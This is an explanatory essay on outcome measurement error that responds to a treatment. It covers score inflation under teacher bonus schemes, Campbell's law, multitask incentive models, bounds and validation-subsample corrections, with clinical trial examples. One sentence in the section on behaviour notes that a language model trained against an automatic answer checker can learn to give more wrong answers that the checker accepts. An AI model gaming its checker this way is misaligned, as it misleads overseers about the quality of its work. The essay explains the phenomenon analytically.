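# Outcome measurement error that responds to the treatment or policy being evaluated

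## What it means for an outcome's error to respond to the treatment

An evaluation estimates a programme's effect by comparing outcomes with and without it. These outcomes are recorded as exam results, survey answers, diagnoses or police register entries, for example, and every way of recording them produces some mistakes. The mistakes often do limited harm because they occur at the same rate on both sides of the comparison. But if the programme changes how often they occur, the measured difference between the two groups combines a real effect with a change in error, and the data give only the sum. Epidemiologists call this differential measurement error of the outcome. Education researchers call one form of it score inflation, in which test scores rise more than the knowledge they are meant to measure. Related problems occur in pollution monitoring, clinical trials and the training of AI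 systems on a measured reward.

In a hypothetical school bonus scheme, an education authority pays teachers a bonus when more of their pupils pass the end-of-year mathematics exam, and it chooses the participating schools by lottery. A year later, 56% of pupils in the bonus schools have a recorded pass, against 43% elsewhere. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, reports that in the 1990s Kentucky and many other US states similarly attached financial rewards and sanctions to the change in a school's scores from one cohort of pupils to the next.

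Because of the lottery, stronger schools did not select themselves into the scheme, so the bonus caused the 13-point gap. It is still unclear whether pupils learned 13 points' worth of mathematics.

### True effect, recorded effect and error

The treatment, A, is what the evaluator wants to judge, in this case the bonus. It equals 1 for pupils in schools that have the bonus and 0 for pupils in the control schools. The bonus raises the stakes of the exam, meaning the rewards or penalties attached to its results. The authority wants to know the true outcome, Y, which is 1 if a pupil has mastered the year's mathematics to the pass standard and 0 if not. The recorded outcome, Y*, is the result in the exam register. Measurement error is Y* − Y. It equals +1 when a pupil who has not reached the standard gets a recorded pass, −1 when a pupil who has reached it gets a recorded fail, and 0 otherwise.

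Since each record is the true outcome plus an error, each group's average record is its average true outcome plus its average error. Subtracting the control group's average from the treated group's gives:

recorded effect = true effect + (mean error under treatment − mean error under control)

Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart (2019), in *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction*, derive the same result for trials of diet and exercise programmes, where participants report their own behaviour. The bias in the estimated effect is the second term, the change in mean error.

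In this example, 40% of pupils in the control schools truly pass. Of the 60% who truly fail, 5% are recorded as passing, which adds 3 points and makes the recorded pass rate 43%. In the bonus schools, 45% truly pass, and 20% of the remaining 55% are recorded as passing, which adds 11 points and makes the recorded pass rate 56%. The bonus raises the true pass rate by 5 points and the mean error by 8 points (from 3 to 11), so the recorded effect is 13 points. It also raises the false-positive rate, the share of truly failing pupils who are recorded as passing, from 5% to 20%.

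A larger sample makes the estimate of the recorded effect more precise but does not remove its bias. If pupils' results are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 17 points with 1,000 pupils in each group, and from 12.6 to 13.4 with 100,000.

Randomisation does not help either, as a causal diagram shows. An arrow in the diagram means that one variable affects another. In the ordinary case, one arrow runs from A to Y and another from Y to Y*. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, draw the differential case with an extra arrow directly from A to Y*. A lottery removes arrows into A, such as one from school quality, but it leaves the extra arrow in place because that arrow points out of A. A randomised trial does estimate the effect of the bonus on recorded passes without bias, but that effect includes both the path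 through Y and the direct path to Y*.

### Why the definition conditions on the true outcome

Mean error can change even when error does not respond to the treatment. Suppose the false-positive rate stays at 5% in both groups. The recorded pass rate is still 43% in the control schools, but in the bonus schools it is now 45% plus 5% of the remaining 55%, or 47.75%, so the recorded effect is 4.75 points. The marking has not changed, but mean error has fallen from 3 points to 2.75 because the scheme left fewer failing pupils who could be wrongly recorded as passing.

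The exact definition therefore compares pupils with the same true outcome. VanderWeele and Li call outcome error nondifferential when

P(Y* | Y, A) = P(Y* | Y),

within levels of whatever background characteristics the analyst holds fixed. In words, for someone who already knows whether a pupil has truly passed, the pupil's group carries no further information about the record. If it does carry some, the error is differential. For a pass-or-fail outcome the condition comes down to two rates: the false-positive rate f, and the sensitivity s, which is the share of truly passing pupils who get a recorded pass. Both must be equal across the groups.

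If p is the true pass rate, the recorded rate is f + (s − f)p. Under nondifferential error, the recorded effect is therefore the true effect multiplied by s − f. In the example, s is 1 and f is 0.05, so a true effect of 5 points is recorded as 4.75. An analyst who knows both rates can recover the true effect by dividing the recorded effect by s − f. The estimators for error-prone health records in *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) build on this idea. When the error is differential, the same correction makes the estimate worse. Applying the 5% false-positive rate measured in the control schools to every school would turn the recorded 13 points into 13.7, further from the truth.

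Given the two rates, 4.75 of the 13 points would have appeared with the recording process unchanged. The other 8.25 points come from a 15-percentage-point increase in the false-positive rate among the 55% of treated pupils who truly fail.

Usage in the literature varies. In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins call outcome error nondifferential when the difference Y* − Y has the same distribution with and without treatment, with no condition on Y. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) repeats that definition. Taken literally, it makes the case with 5% in both groups differential, since 3% of control pupils and 2.75% of treated pupils have a false pass. Hernán and Cole mostly resolve the disagreement in *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias* (2009), where they use "error" for all the factors other than Y that determine Y*. A marker's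 tendency to pass one failing script in twenty is such a factor, and it is the same in both groups, so the error is nondifferential in this sense.

Differential error is also distinct from a biased effect. Suppose the bonus raised the false-positive rate to 10% but also made markers fail about 5.6% of the pupils who deserved to pass. The false passes would add 5.5 points and the false fails would remove 2.5, so mean error would stay at 3 and the recorded effect would be exactly right, even though the error is differential. Ackerman and colleagues note that errors in a continuous outcome can likewise behave differently in the two groups without biasing the estimate, if their means are equal. They also write that outcome error biases an average effect only when it is differential. That is true when the error adds to a continuous score independently of its true value, but not quite true for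 a yes-or-no outcome, as the 4.75 shows.

### Changing the record, or changing what the record responds to

A false-positive rate can rise from 5% to 20% in two ways. Let b stand for a pupil's own performance on the day, that is, what the pupil puts on the paper. Then

P(Y* = 1 | Y, A) = the sum over all b of P(Y* = 1 | b, Y, A) × P(b | Y, A).

The treatment can affect either factor. The first, recording, is the result a given performance receives, and the second, behaviour, is how pupils with a given level of mastery perform.

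When the treatment affects how outcomes are recorded, the same performance gets a different record. Teachers may alter answer sheets after the exam, as some did in Chicago, or mark borderline scripts more leniently. Reporting can also change without anyone being dishonest. Hernán and Cole describe doctors who suspect that a drug harms the liver and so monitor the patients taking it more closely, which leads to unequal numbers of diagnoses for equal amounts of liver damage. In trials without blinding, participants know which treatment they received, and some overstate their improvement out of politeness to the investigators. Heng and Shaw (2022) list this as courtesy bias in *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments Subject to Outcome Misclassification*.

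When the treatment acts on behaviour, the recording rule stays fixed, but the treatment leads people to do more of whatever the rule overrates. The problem would remain even if a machine scored every script identically in all schools. Koretz gives an example from test preparation. Exam questions on Pythagoras' theorem often use whole-number triangles such as 3:4:5, and one preparation book for the Massachusetts tests suggested memorising the common ones. A pupil who has done so will answer correctly that a right triangle with short sides 6 and 8 has a long side of 10, but may not know how to find the long side when the short sides are 4 and 5. If such tricks get 5% of failing pupils past the exam in the control schools, and coaching raises that to 20% in the bonus schools, the register shows the same 43% and 56% as before. Training a language model against an automatic checker of its answers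 can likewise lead it to give more wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Koretz distinguishes coaching, which exploits incidental features of a test such as its question format, its scoring rubrics or the numbers it tends to use, from reallocation, where teachers move time towards the topics that the test emphasises. Reallocation can inflate a score even when every item on the test is accurate. Suppose a syllabus has ten equally important topics, the exam always covers the same five, and pupils start with 50% mastery of each. Teachers then shift their hours, and mastery rises to 70% on the tested topics and falls to 40% on the others. The exam score rises by 20 points, although average mastery of the syllabus rises by only 5.

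Neither practice is always a distortion. If the exam emphasises the topics that matter most, moving time towards them is good teaching. Koretz also accepts that some coaching may be desirable in the rare case where a test's format is so odd that it lowers scores below what pupils know. Suppose the odd format causes one in ten deserving pupils in the control schools to fail, coaching removes the problem in the bonus schools, and there are no false passes. The recorded pass rates are then 36% in the control schools and 45% in the bonus schools. The true effect is still 5 points, but the recorded effect is 9, even though coaching has made the bonus schools' results accurate.

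### Whether coaching is an error at all

Cheating clearly causes error in exam scores. Coaching is a harder case, because the pupil did write the correct answer. A defender of the bonus scheme could say that the exam is the agreed definition of success, that more pupils met it, and that people who call the higher scores an error are objecting to the syllabus.

The defender is right under that definition. If Y means "answers these questions correctly", the pupil with the memorised triangles has Y = 1 and Y* = 1, and the true effect equals the recorded one. Error appears only when Y is something wider than the test, such as being able to use Pythagoras' theorem. Koretz calls this wider thing the target of inference, and notes that it is often broader than even the official curriculum standards. Nearly everyone who reads an exam result, including parents and employers, cares about some such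 target rather than last June's particular questions. Koretz quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised achievement tests, that the behaviour a widely used test measures tends to become "the real objective of instruction", so that scores track the ultimate objective less and less well.

RISE Programme's *considering construct validity* describes a literacy programme, a cheaper version of which raised pupils' letter recognition by 0.41 standard deviations, while its gains in overall reading were small and statistically insignificant. An evaluator who wants to know about letter recognition can take 0.41 as the result, but the same figure greatly overstates the programme's success if letter recognition is a stand-in for reading.

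Some authors would not use the word "error" here. Parry's *Introduction to measurement and indicators*, a guide from the evaluation network J-PAL, separates measurement error, which arises while collecting data, from validity error, where an indicator maps badly onto the concept. The distinction is useful for fixing a survey, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of an effect, since a treatment that widens the gap between indicator and concept adds to the recorded effect just as altered answer sheets do. The main drawback of counting coaching as error is that the answer then depends on the choice of Y, which data can't settle. After seeing the results, a critic can widen the target to find inflation almost anywhere, or a defender can narrow it until any inflation disappears. An evaluator can guard against both by stating the target before the results come in.

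### Noise, missing outcomes and the wrong curve

Random noise is a milder problem than differential error. When errors on a continuous score average zero in both groups, they widen the uncertainty around the estimated effect, which a larger sample reduces. When errors on a yes-or-no outcome occur at the same rates in both groups, they shrink the estimated effect towards zero. Hernán and Robins imagine an experimenter who looks up at the sky to see whether passers-by do the same, and an assistant who misses half of those who look up. If 60% truly look up when the experimenter does and 20% otherwise, the assistant records 30% and 10%, half the true difference. If the true difference were zero, the recorded difference would also be zero, whereas differential error can produce an apparent effect when there is none.

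Missing outcomes can mislead even when every recorded outcome is correct. If 40 of a school's 100 pupils would pass an exam, and the headteacher persuades ten of the others to stay at home that day, the pass rate among those who sit it rises from 40% to 44%. Hernán and Robins treat this as selection bias. They correct it by giving extra weight to pupils who sat the exam and resemble those who did not, which works if the analyst has measured what affects both absence and results. When the outcome is mismeasured, the true value is missing for everybody, so there is nobody to give extra weight to. *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) does adapt missing-data methods to background variables measured with error, but these methods need outside information on how the true and recorded values relate.

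A regression with the wrong functional form, say a straight line through a curved relationship, also gives a wrong effect from good-looking data. Here the cure is in the data. A more flexible model, given enough observations, finds the curve. In the bonus example there is no curve to find: the estimate is a plain difference between two averages and assumes no functional form at all. A flexible model can at best describe perfectly how Y* depends on the treatment, and the missing piece is how Y* relates to Y in each group. Very different states of affairs produce the same 56%:

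| Treated pupils who truly pass | False-positive rate under treatment | Recorded pass rate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.7% | 5% | 56% | +13.7 points |
| 45% | 20% | 56% | +5 points |
| 40% | 26.7% | 56% | 0 |
| 37% | 30.2% | 56% | −3 points |

Each row assumes the same control schools, with 40% truly passing and a 5% false-positive rate. The exam register alone cannot show which row is correct. The evaluator can try to rule some out by setting limits on how far the false-positive rate could plausibly have moved, as in bounds and sensitivity analysis. Otherwise the evaluator needs new information, such as an audit measure, which is a second measurement of the same outcome that the treatment is less able to distort.

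That information has to be collected under the treatment. An evaluator can estimate each group's error rates by re-measuring some pupils in both groups with a trusted instrument, which is the design that *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) assumes. Ackerman and colleagues point out that validation studies usually cover only ordinary conditions, which correspond to the control group, so they would reveal the control group's 5% error rate but not the treatment group's 20%. The same problem arises in testing. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, argued that traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for judging score gains once stakes are high. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, accept that evidence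 gathered when little depends on the scores cannot support their use for accountability.

### When the error hides a benefit

In the decomposition, the change in error can make a treatment look worse as well as better. Parry describes a health campaign that reduces a disease but raises recorded cases because it sends more people to the doctor. Something similar may have happened in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which randomly assigned men to the drug finasteride or a placebo. Heng and Shaw report that doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in 803 of 4,368 men on finasteride (18.4%) and 1,147 of 4,692 on placebo (24.4%), a clear benefit. But the drug seemed to promote high-grade cancers, the more dangerous kind, which were diagnosed in 280 of 4,358 men on finasteride (6.4%) and 237 of 4,679 on placebo (5.1%).

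Finasteride also shrinks the prostate, and a biopsy needle is more likely to hit a dangerous tumour in a smaller gland. *A tale of two trials* (Lacy and Kyprianou, 2014), a review of the evidence, reports an analysis that compared biopsies with glands that surgeons later removed. The rate at which biopsies had mistaken high-grade tumours for low-grade ones was 52.6% in the placebo group and 34.6% in the finasteride group. The drug made the record of high-grade tumours more complete, which made the drug look dangerous. Blinding does not prevent this, because the drug changes the gland and not anyone's judgement.

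It is less certain how much benefit the extra detection concealed. One analysis estimated that if every man with a positive biopsy had had his prostate removed, surgeons would have found 27% fewer high-grade cancers with finasteride. Other models in the review show no difference between the groups. The trial also lacked final outcomes for a large share of its men, many of whom declined the last biopsy. *Does finasteride affect the severity of prostate cancer?* lists dropout and altered grading as separate possible explanations for the puzzle. Correcting the grading does not supply the missing outcomes for men who had no biopsy.

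## What theory predicts: the size of the bias and why incentives create it

The exam register in the bonus example supplies two numbers, a recorded pass rate of 43% in the control schools and one of 56% in the bonus schools. Six unknown numbers lie behind them, because each group has its own true pass rate p, sensitivity s (the share of truly passing pupils who get a recorded pass) and false-positive rate f. With the subscript 0 for the control schools and 1 for the bonus schools,

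p*₀ = f₀ + (s₀ − f₀)p₀

p*₁ = f₁ + (s₁ − f₁)p₁.

An evaluator who knew s and f in both groups could solve each equation for its true pass rate and subtract:

true effect = (p*₁ − f₁)/(s₁ − f₁) − (p*₀ − f₀)/(s₀ − f₀).

In the example this gives (0.56 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 45%, for the bonus schools and (0.43 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 40%, for the control schools. The difference is the true effect of 5 points. *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (Jiang and Ding, 2019) derives the same formula for trials in which some people ignore their assigned treatment, except that it also divides by the difference in take-up between the groups, which is 1 when everybody complies.

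Jiang and Ding point out that the true effect can have the opposite sign to the recorded one. Suppose the bonus makes markers more generous to both deserving and undeserving pupils, so that sensitivity rises from 85% to 100% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 20%. The recorded pass rates are still 43% in the control schools and 56% in the bonus schools, but the formula now gives true pass rates of 47.5% and 45%, so the bonus has slightly reduced mastery.

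We cannot get the missing rates from the lottery, because s₁ and f₁ describe marking and test-taking under the bonus, and nobody in the control schools sits an exam under it. Adding more pupils would still leave two equations and six unknowns.

The formula does expose some wrong guesses about s and f, because a recorded rate is an average of the two and must lie between them. In *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, Cappelleri and Chambers (2021) corrected results from a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in which men rated their own erectile function. An earlier study had estimated that a four-point improvement indicated real benefit with a sensitivity of 74% and a false-positive rate of 27%. In the trial, 85 of the 112 men on sildenafil (76%) reported such an improvement. Because this rate was above the assumed sensitivity, the correction produced 116.5 true responders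 out of 112. Cappelleri and Chambers then raised the assumed sensitivity to 76%, which makes 99.8% of the men on the drug true responders. Chance could explain such a small excess, but only if almost every man truly improved. It seems more likely that the earlier study's error rates did not hold for these men.

Even when the corrected response rates are possible, their ratio can be very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. With a different threshold, a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 12%, the same trial's recorded response rates of 48% and 14% become 43% and 2%, and the ratio between them rises from 3.5 to 18.8. If the false-positive rate were 10%, the corrected ratio would be about 10, while the corrected difference would fall only from about 40 points to 39.

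### Bounds when the error rates are known only roughly

An evaluator who does not know the error rates may still be willing to assume ranges for them. The corrected pass rate falls as f rises, because more of the recorded passes are false, and as s rises, because fewer true passes go unrecorded. The lowest possible true effect therefore comes from using the highest values of f and s in the bonus schools and the lowest in the control schools, and the highest possible effect comes from doing the reverse. For recorded pass rates of 43% and 56%, the limits are as follows.

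| Sensitivity in both groups | False-positive rate, control | False-positive rate, bonus | Possible true effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3–7% | 5–25% | +0.1 to +15.0 |
| 100% | 3–7% | 5–30% | −4.1 to +15.0 |
| 95–100% | 3–7% | 5–25% | −2.1 to +18.0 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | −43 to +56 |

What the evaluator can conclude about the sign of the effect depends on whether they can rule out a false-positive rate of 30% in the bonus schools or only rates above 30%, and on whether markers ever fail a deserving pupil. More pupils would not narrow the bounds in any row of the table, because the width of the bounds reflects the limits of the research design. Sampling uncertainty is additional. Imai and Yamamoto make this point about bounds in general in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, although their own results concern a mismeasured treatment, not a mismeasured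 outcome.

Knowing only the direction of the error usually lets us limit the true effect on one side. Suppose the control schools' false-positive rate is 5%, sensitivity is perfect, and the bonus can only raise the false-positive rate. Then the true effect is at most 13.7 points, and it could be far lower.

Huang and Makar, in *Conditional differential measurement error*, derive both an upper and a lower limit by adding a comparison group. They assume that the treatment distorts the record only in a known subgroup, and that the distortion has the same sign as any real difference between the treatment's effect in that subgroup and its effect in everyone else. They apply the method to a large trial of dietary advice, in which they suspect that the oldest women misreported what they ate.

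Suppose that in the bonus scheme, outside examiners mark the papers in some schools and teachers mark their own pupils' papers in others. The recorded effect is 6 points in the externally marked schools and 13 points in the self-marking schools. If the bonus truly works at least as well in the self-marking schools, the true effect there lies between 6 and 13 points. That condition is doubtful because teachers who can earn the bonus through generous marking have less reason to earn it through teaching, so the true effect in their schools could well be below 6 points.

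### How much error would explain the effect away

Ranges for four separate rates are hard to defend, so VanderWeele and Li reduce the problem to one number. They work with the risk ratio, which here is the recorded pass rate in the bonus schools divided by that in the control schools: 56/43, or about 1.30. They prove that if the treatment does not lower the true outcome, then

true risk ratio ≥ recorded risk ratio / max(s₁/s₀, f₁/f₀).

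The two ratios in the denominator, s₁/s₀ and f₁/f₀, measure how strongly the treatment affects the record among pupils with the same true outcome. For the bonus to have no true effect, at least one of them must be 1.30 or more. This is because, when the true pass rates are equal, the recorded risk ratio is a weighted average of the two ratios and so cannot exceed the larger one.

In the example, every deserving pupil in the control schools already passes, so s₁/s₀ cannot exceed 1 and only false passes could explain the result. The false-positive rate would have to rise from 5% to at least 6.5%. VanderWeele and Li suggest repeating the calculation for the confidence limit nearest to 1. With 1,000 pupils in each group, that limit is about 1.19, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 6%.

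Error cannot account for the whole recorded effect if the false-positive rate is below 6.5%, but it may or may not do so above that threshold. A rise to 6.5% would not make the bonus worthless, because false passes make up only 3 of the 43 points in the control schools, and multiplying them by 1.30 adds less than one point. The false-positive rate has to reach 26.7% before the true effect is zero. At the actual rate of 20%, f₁/f₀ is 4, so the inequality guarantees only that the true risk ratio is above 0.33, which doesn't help someone who already assumes that it is at least 1. The method also doesn't show how likely a particular ratio is, which has to be judged from knowledge of the schools.

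The analyst can do better here by counting recorded fails, which drop from 57% to 44%, a ratio of 0.77. If no deserving pupil fails, all recorded fails are genuine, and the recorded ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by (1 − f₁)/(1 − f₀). False passes account for the whole drop if that factor is 0.77, which puts the exact threshold for f₁ at 26.7%. When f₁ is 20%, the factor is 0.84 and the true ratio is 0.92, matching the true failure rates of 55% and 60%. If markers in either group fail some deserving pupils, sensitivity is no longer perfect and the analyst again has only an inequality.

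VanderWeele and Li also compare differential error with unmeasured confounding, in which a background factor influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. To explain away a risk ratio of 1.1, a confounder needs a risk ratio of 1.43 with both the treatment and the outcome, whereas differential error in the outcome could do so with a risk ratio of 1.1. They do not conclude that measurement error is always the larger danger, since outcomes such as death are often recorded quite accurately.

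For test scores and other continuous outcomes they give a linear version. If the record rises by γ₁ under treatment among people with the same true score, and by γ₂ for each point of true score, then

true effect = (recorded effect − γ₁)/γ₂.

Suppose scores rise by 0.30 standard deviations, and coaching raises a pupil's score by 0.20 at any given level of mastery. If γ₂ is 1, the true effect is 0.10. The formula assumes that coaching adds the same amount for weak and strong pupils.

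### Measuring the error in both groups

All of these methods use assumptions in place of missing information. Re-measuring some pupils in both groups can supply that information. Among re-examined pupils in the bonus schools, the share of true fails recorded as passing estimates f₁, and the share of true passes recorded as passing estimates s₁. The same shares in the control schools estimate f₀ and s₀. The correction formula can then use these four estimates, which are subject to sampling error.

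*Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* works through a real case. The ASPIRE trial randomly assigned 30 American paediatric clinics to two ways of getting clinicians to deliver a firearm-safety programme, which consisted of advice on storage and the offer of a free cable lock. Half of the clinics got a prompt in the electronic health record, and the others got the prompt plus training and continuing support. Clinicians recorded whether they had delivered the programme at about 47,000 visits. For 4,621 of those visits, parents also answered a survey on whether they had received it, and the analysis treats their answers as the truth. The paper's counts for the surveyed visits give these rates:

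| | Prompt only | Prompt and support |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician recorded delivery | 31.4% | 45.2% |
| Parent reported receiving it | 27.8% | 37.2% |
| Sensitivity of the clinician's record | 57.8% | 83.8% |
| False-positive rate of the clinician's record | 21.3% | 22.4% |

The extra support hardly changed the false-positive rate, but it made clinicians much more likely to record the programme when parents had received it. This better record-keeping helped raise the recorded effect to 13.8 points, compared with 9.4 points based on parents' reports.

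If the survey had covered only the clinics with the prompt alone, an analyst would have had to apply those clinics' error rates to everyone. Dividing 13.8 by 0.578 − 0.213 would have given an effect of about 38 points, while the uncorrected 13.8 points is much closer to the parents' account. A correction that assumes equal error rates always enlarges the effect, even when measurement error has already exaggerated it.

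For all visits, the clinicians' records alone give an effect of 13.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 30.3. The corrected estimate, which also allows error rates to vary with patient and clinic characteristics, is 11.1 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 23.5, so the effect is no longer statistically significant.

The surveyed parents were not a random sample. Parents who had received the programme may have been more willing to answer, which would bias a simple comparison of survey answers. It need not bias the error rates, because each rate is a proportion among parents with the same true outcome. If twice as many recipients respond, the share of them whose clinician recorded delivery stays the same. The method does require that, among parents who received the same thing and have the same measured characteristics, response is unrelated to the clinician's record. This is plausible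 because parents never saw the record. The paper acknowledges that parents may misremember the visit, so the correction recovers delivery as parents perceived it.

In the paper's simulations, error rates varied with patients' measured characteristics, and the true effect was about 17 points. An analysis that let error differ by treatment but ignored those characteristics underestimated the effect by about 6 points.

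The size of the validation subsample also limits precision. Suppose a million pupils sit the exam in the bonus example, sensitivity is known to be perfect, and the evaluator re-examines enough pupils to find 200 true fails in each group. Uncertainty in the estimates of f₀ and f₁ then gives the true effect of 5 points a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 9.3. Finding 800 true fails in each group would make the interval about half as wide, but collecting more exam records would not improve the estimate.

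When the outcome is continuous, accurate measurements for a fairly small subsample can be enough to correct the bias. Deutschmann and Tjernström, in *Measurement error, validation data, and program evaluation*, used data from a Kenyan farm experiment in which treated farmers misreported their acreage less than others. The estimated effect on the logarithm of maize output was 0.36 using GPS measurements of acreage and 0.16 using farmers' own reports. Correcting the reports with accurate measurements for 10% of the sample brought the estimate back to 0.36.

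Ackerman and colleagues show that validation data from outside a trial may misstate even the control group's error. This happens when a characteristic that affects how people report, such as age, has a different average in the validation study than in the trial. For example, people might overstate their daily exercise by an extra minute for each year of age. If the validation study's members are ten years older on average than the trial's participants, the validation data will overstate the control group's mean error by ten minutes a day. Ackerman and colleagues reduce this bias by giving more weight to members of the validation study who resemble the trial's participants. The weights can't supply the missing mean error under treatment, so the analyst still has to assume a value for it, and any change in that value changes the estimated effect by the same amount.

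### Why stakes change the error

The correction formula takes f₁ as given. Theories of incentives suggest why f₁ would differ from f₀ and why the gap would widen as the stakes rise.

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1979), by Donald Campbell, contains the best-known statement of the problem. Campbell wrote that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the social process it is supposed to monitor. Evaluators need to separate these effects, because corrupting the indicator changes the measurement error, while distorting the process changes the true outcome, which may get worse even as the indicator improves. Campbell was generalising from cases such as police statistics and school tests. His generalisation doesn't specify the size of either effect, so it can't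 be used to predict whether a particular bonus will produce mostly learning or mostly error.

Economists have tried to fill that gap with models in which a worker divides effort between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a teacher as their leading example. The teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and effort t₂ into higher-order thinking, which no test measures. Pay consists of a fixed amount plus a bonus rate α for each point of measured performance. The teacher weighs expected pay against the private cost of effort, C(t₁, t₂), and against the risk that comes with a noisy score. If the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching, the best bonus rate for the employer is

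α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which more effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises with effort on that task. The teacher's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the noise in the test.

The numerator is the value of one more unit of basic-skills work minus the value of the higher-order teaching it displaces, which is C₁₂/C₂₂ units. Suppose basic-skills work is worth 3 per unit and higher-order teaching is worth 4. If each extra unit of basic-skills work displaces half a unit of higher-order teaching, the net value is 3 − 2 = 1 and a bonus is worthwhile. If it displaces a whole unit, the net value is 3 − 4 = −1. The formula then gives a negative bonus, which is a penalty on a task that is valuable in itself,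 and an employer who can't impose a penalty does best with no bonus. A perfectly accurate test would not change this, because removing the noise affects only the denominator.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme version for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure the builder's punctuality but not his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If both draw on the same pool of effort, any bonus for punctuality pulls all effort away from detail, so the best contract is a fixed payment, even when the builder does not mind risk. This result assumes that the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus, just as the case for paying teachers a flat salary assumes that they would teach reasonably well without one.

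The same framework covers actions that raise the score but create no value. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, caught in 1989 passing answers to pupils before a statewide test. They also note that one can replace the random noise in their model with an employee's ability to manipulate the measure by wasting some effort, and get the same choice of bonus. The employer sets the bonus rate so that the gain from genuine work balances the loss from manipulation.

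In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), the economist George Baker gave another reason for weak incentives. In his model, a worker observes the circumstances before choosing how hard to work, and the employer can pay only for a performance measure because nobody can verify the true value of the work. The best bonus rate depends on whether effort raises the measure most in the same circumstances in which it raises value most. Let P be the effect of a unit of effort on the measure and V its effect on true value, and suppose the cost of effort is half its square. The best bonus rate is then the average of V × P divided by the average of P².

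Suppose half of a teacher's pupils are close to the pass mark and half are far below it, and an hour of help is worth 1 to any pupil. If an hour also adds 1 to the measure for every pupil, the best bonus rate is 1. But a pass rate responds only to pupils near the pass mark. If an hour adds 2 to the measure for them and nothing for the others, its average effect on the measure is still 1, but the teacher helps only the pupils near the pass mark. The best bonus rate falls to one half, and the benefit that the bonus can generate also halves.

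A strong correlation between test scores and mastery in ordinary years is poor evidence that a test is a good basis for a bonus. The correlation describes how scores and mastery vary together across pupils, but in Baker's model the value of the bonus depends on how scores and mastery each respond to what the teacher does. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that their model and Baker's are closely related, because effort in each set of circumstances can count as a separate task.

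### A teacher who can teach or raise scores

A small numerical model shows how the true effect and the error can change as a bonus grows. A teacher chooses hours of teaching, t, and hours of score-raising, g, such as drilling pupils in tricks that work only on this exam. An hour of teaching adds one point each to mastery and the exam score. An hour of score-raising adds three points to the score and nothing to mastery. The error in the average score is therefore 3g.

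The teacher gets a bonus b for each point on the exam score, and values an hour of teaching at 10 for its own sake. Work is tiring, at a cost of half the square of total hours. Score-raising has an additional cost of half the square of g, which stands for a bad conscience or the risk of getting caught. The teacher maximises

b(t + 3g) + 10t − ½(t + g)² − ½g².

An hour of teaching is worth b + 10 to the teacher, and an hour of score-raising is worth 3b. When b is below 5, teaching is worth more, so the teacher spends b + 10 hours teaching and none raising scores. When b is above 5, the two conditions for a maximum are t + g = b + 10 and t + 2g = 3b, where t is hours of teaching and g is hours of score-raising. Solving them gives g = 2b − 10 and t = 20 − b.

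| Bonus per point | Hours of teaching | Hours of score-raising | True effect on mastery | Change in error | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | +4 | +6 | +10 |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | +2 | +18 | +20 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| 12 | 8 | 14 | −2 | +42 | +40 |

Up to a rate of 5, the bonus works as intended and the recorded effect is correct. Beyond that, each unit of bonus takes away an hour of teaching and adds two hours of score-raising. The recorded effect then grows five times as fast as before, while the true effect shrinks. An authority that tried several bonus rates and kept the one with the largest recorded effect would choose 12, which leaves pupils worse off than no bonus at all. A pilot at a low rate would also be a poor guide, because an evaluator could validate the exam carefully at a rate of 5, find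 no inflation, and learn nothing about what happens at 10.

The reversal depends on the numbers, which are invented. Suppose auditors make score-raising four times as burdensome for the teacher, so that the last term becomes 2g². Above the threshold, the teacher then does (b − 5)/2 hours of score-raising and 12.5 + b/2 hours of teaching. At a bonus of 10, mastery is 7.5 points higher than with no bonus and the recorded effect is 15 points, so half of the recorded effect is error. But the true effect is larger than the best the authority could achieve without the auditors, and it keeps rising with the bonus.

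### When a bonus still helps

In all these models, incentives can be worthwhile even when the measure is imperfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula justifies a bonus for the measured task as long as that task is worth more than the work it displaces. The bonus should be larger if C₁₂ is negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. For example, if pupils who read fluently are also easier to teach to reason, a reading bonus will encourage teachers to work on both. Much of the disagreement over test-based pay is about the empirical question of whether basic skills and higher-order thinking compete or support each other in classrooms.

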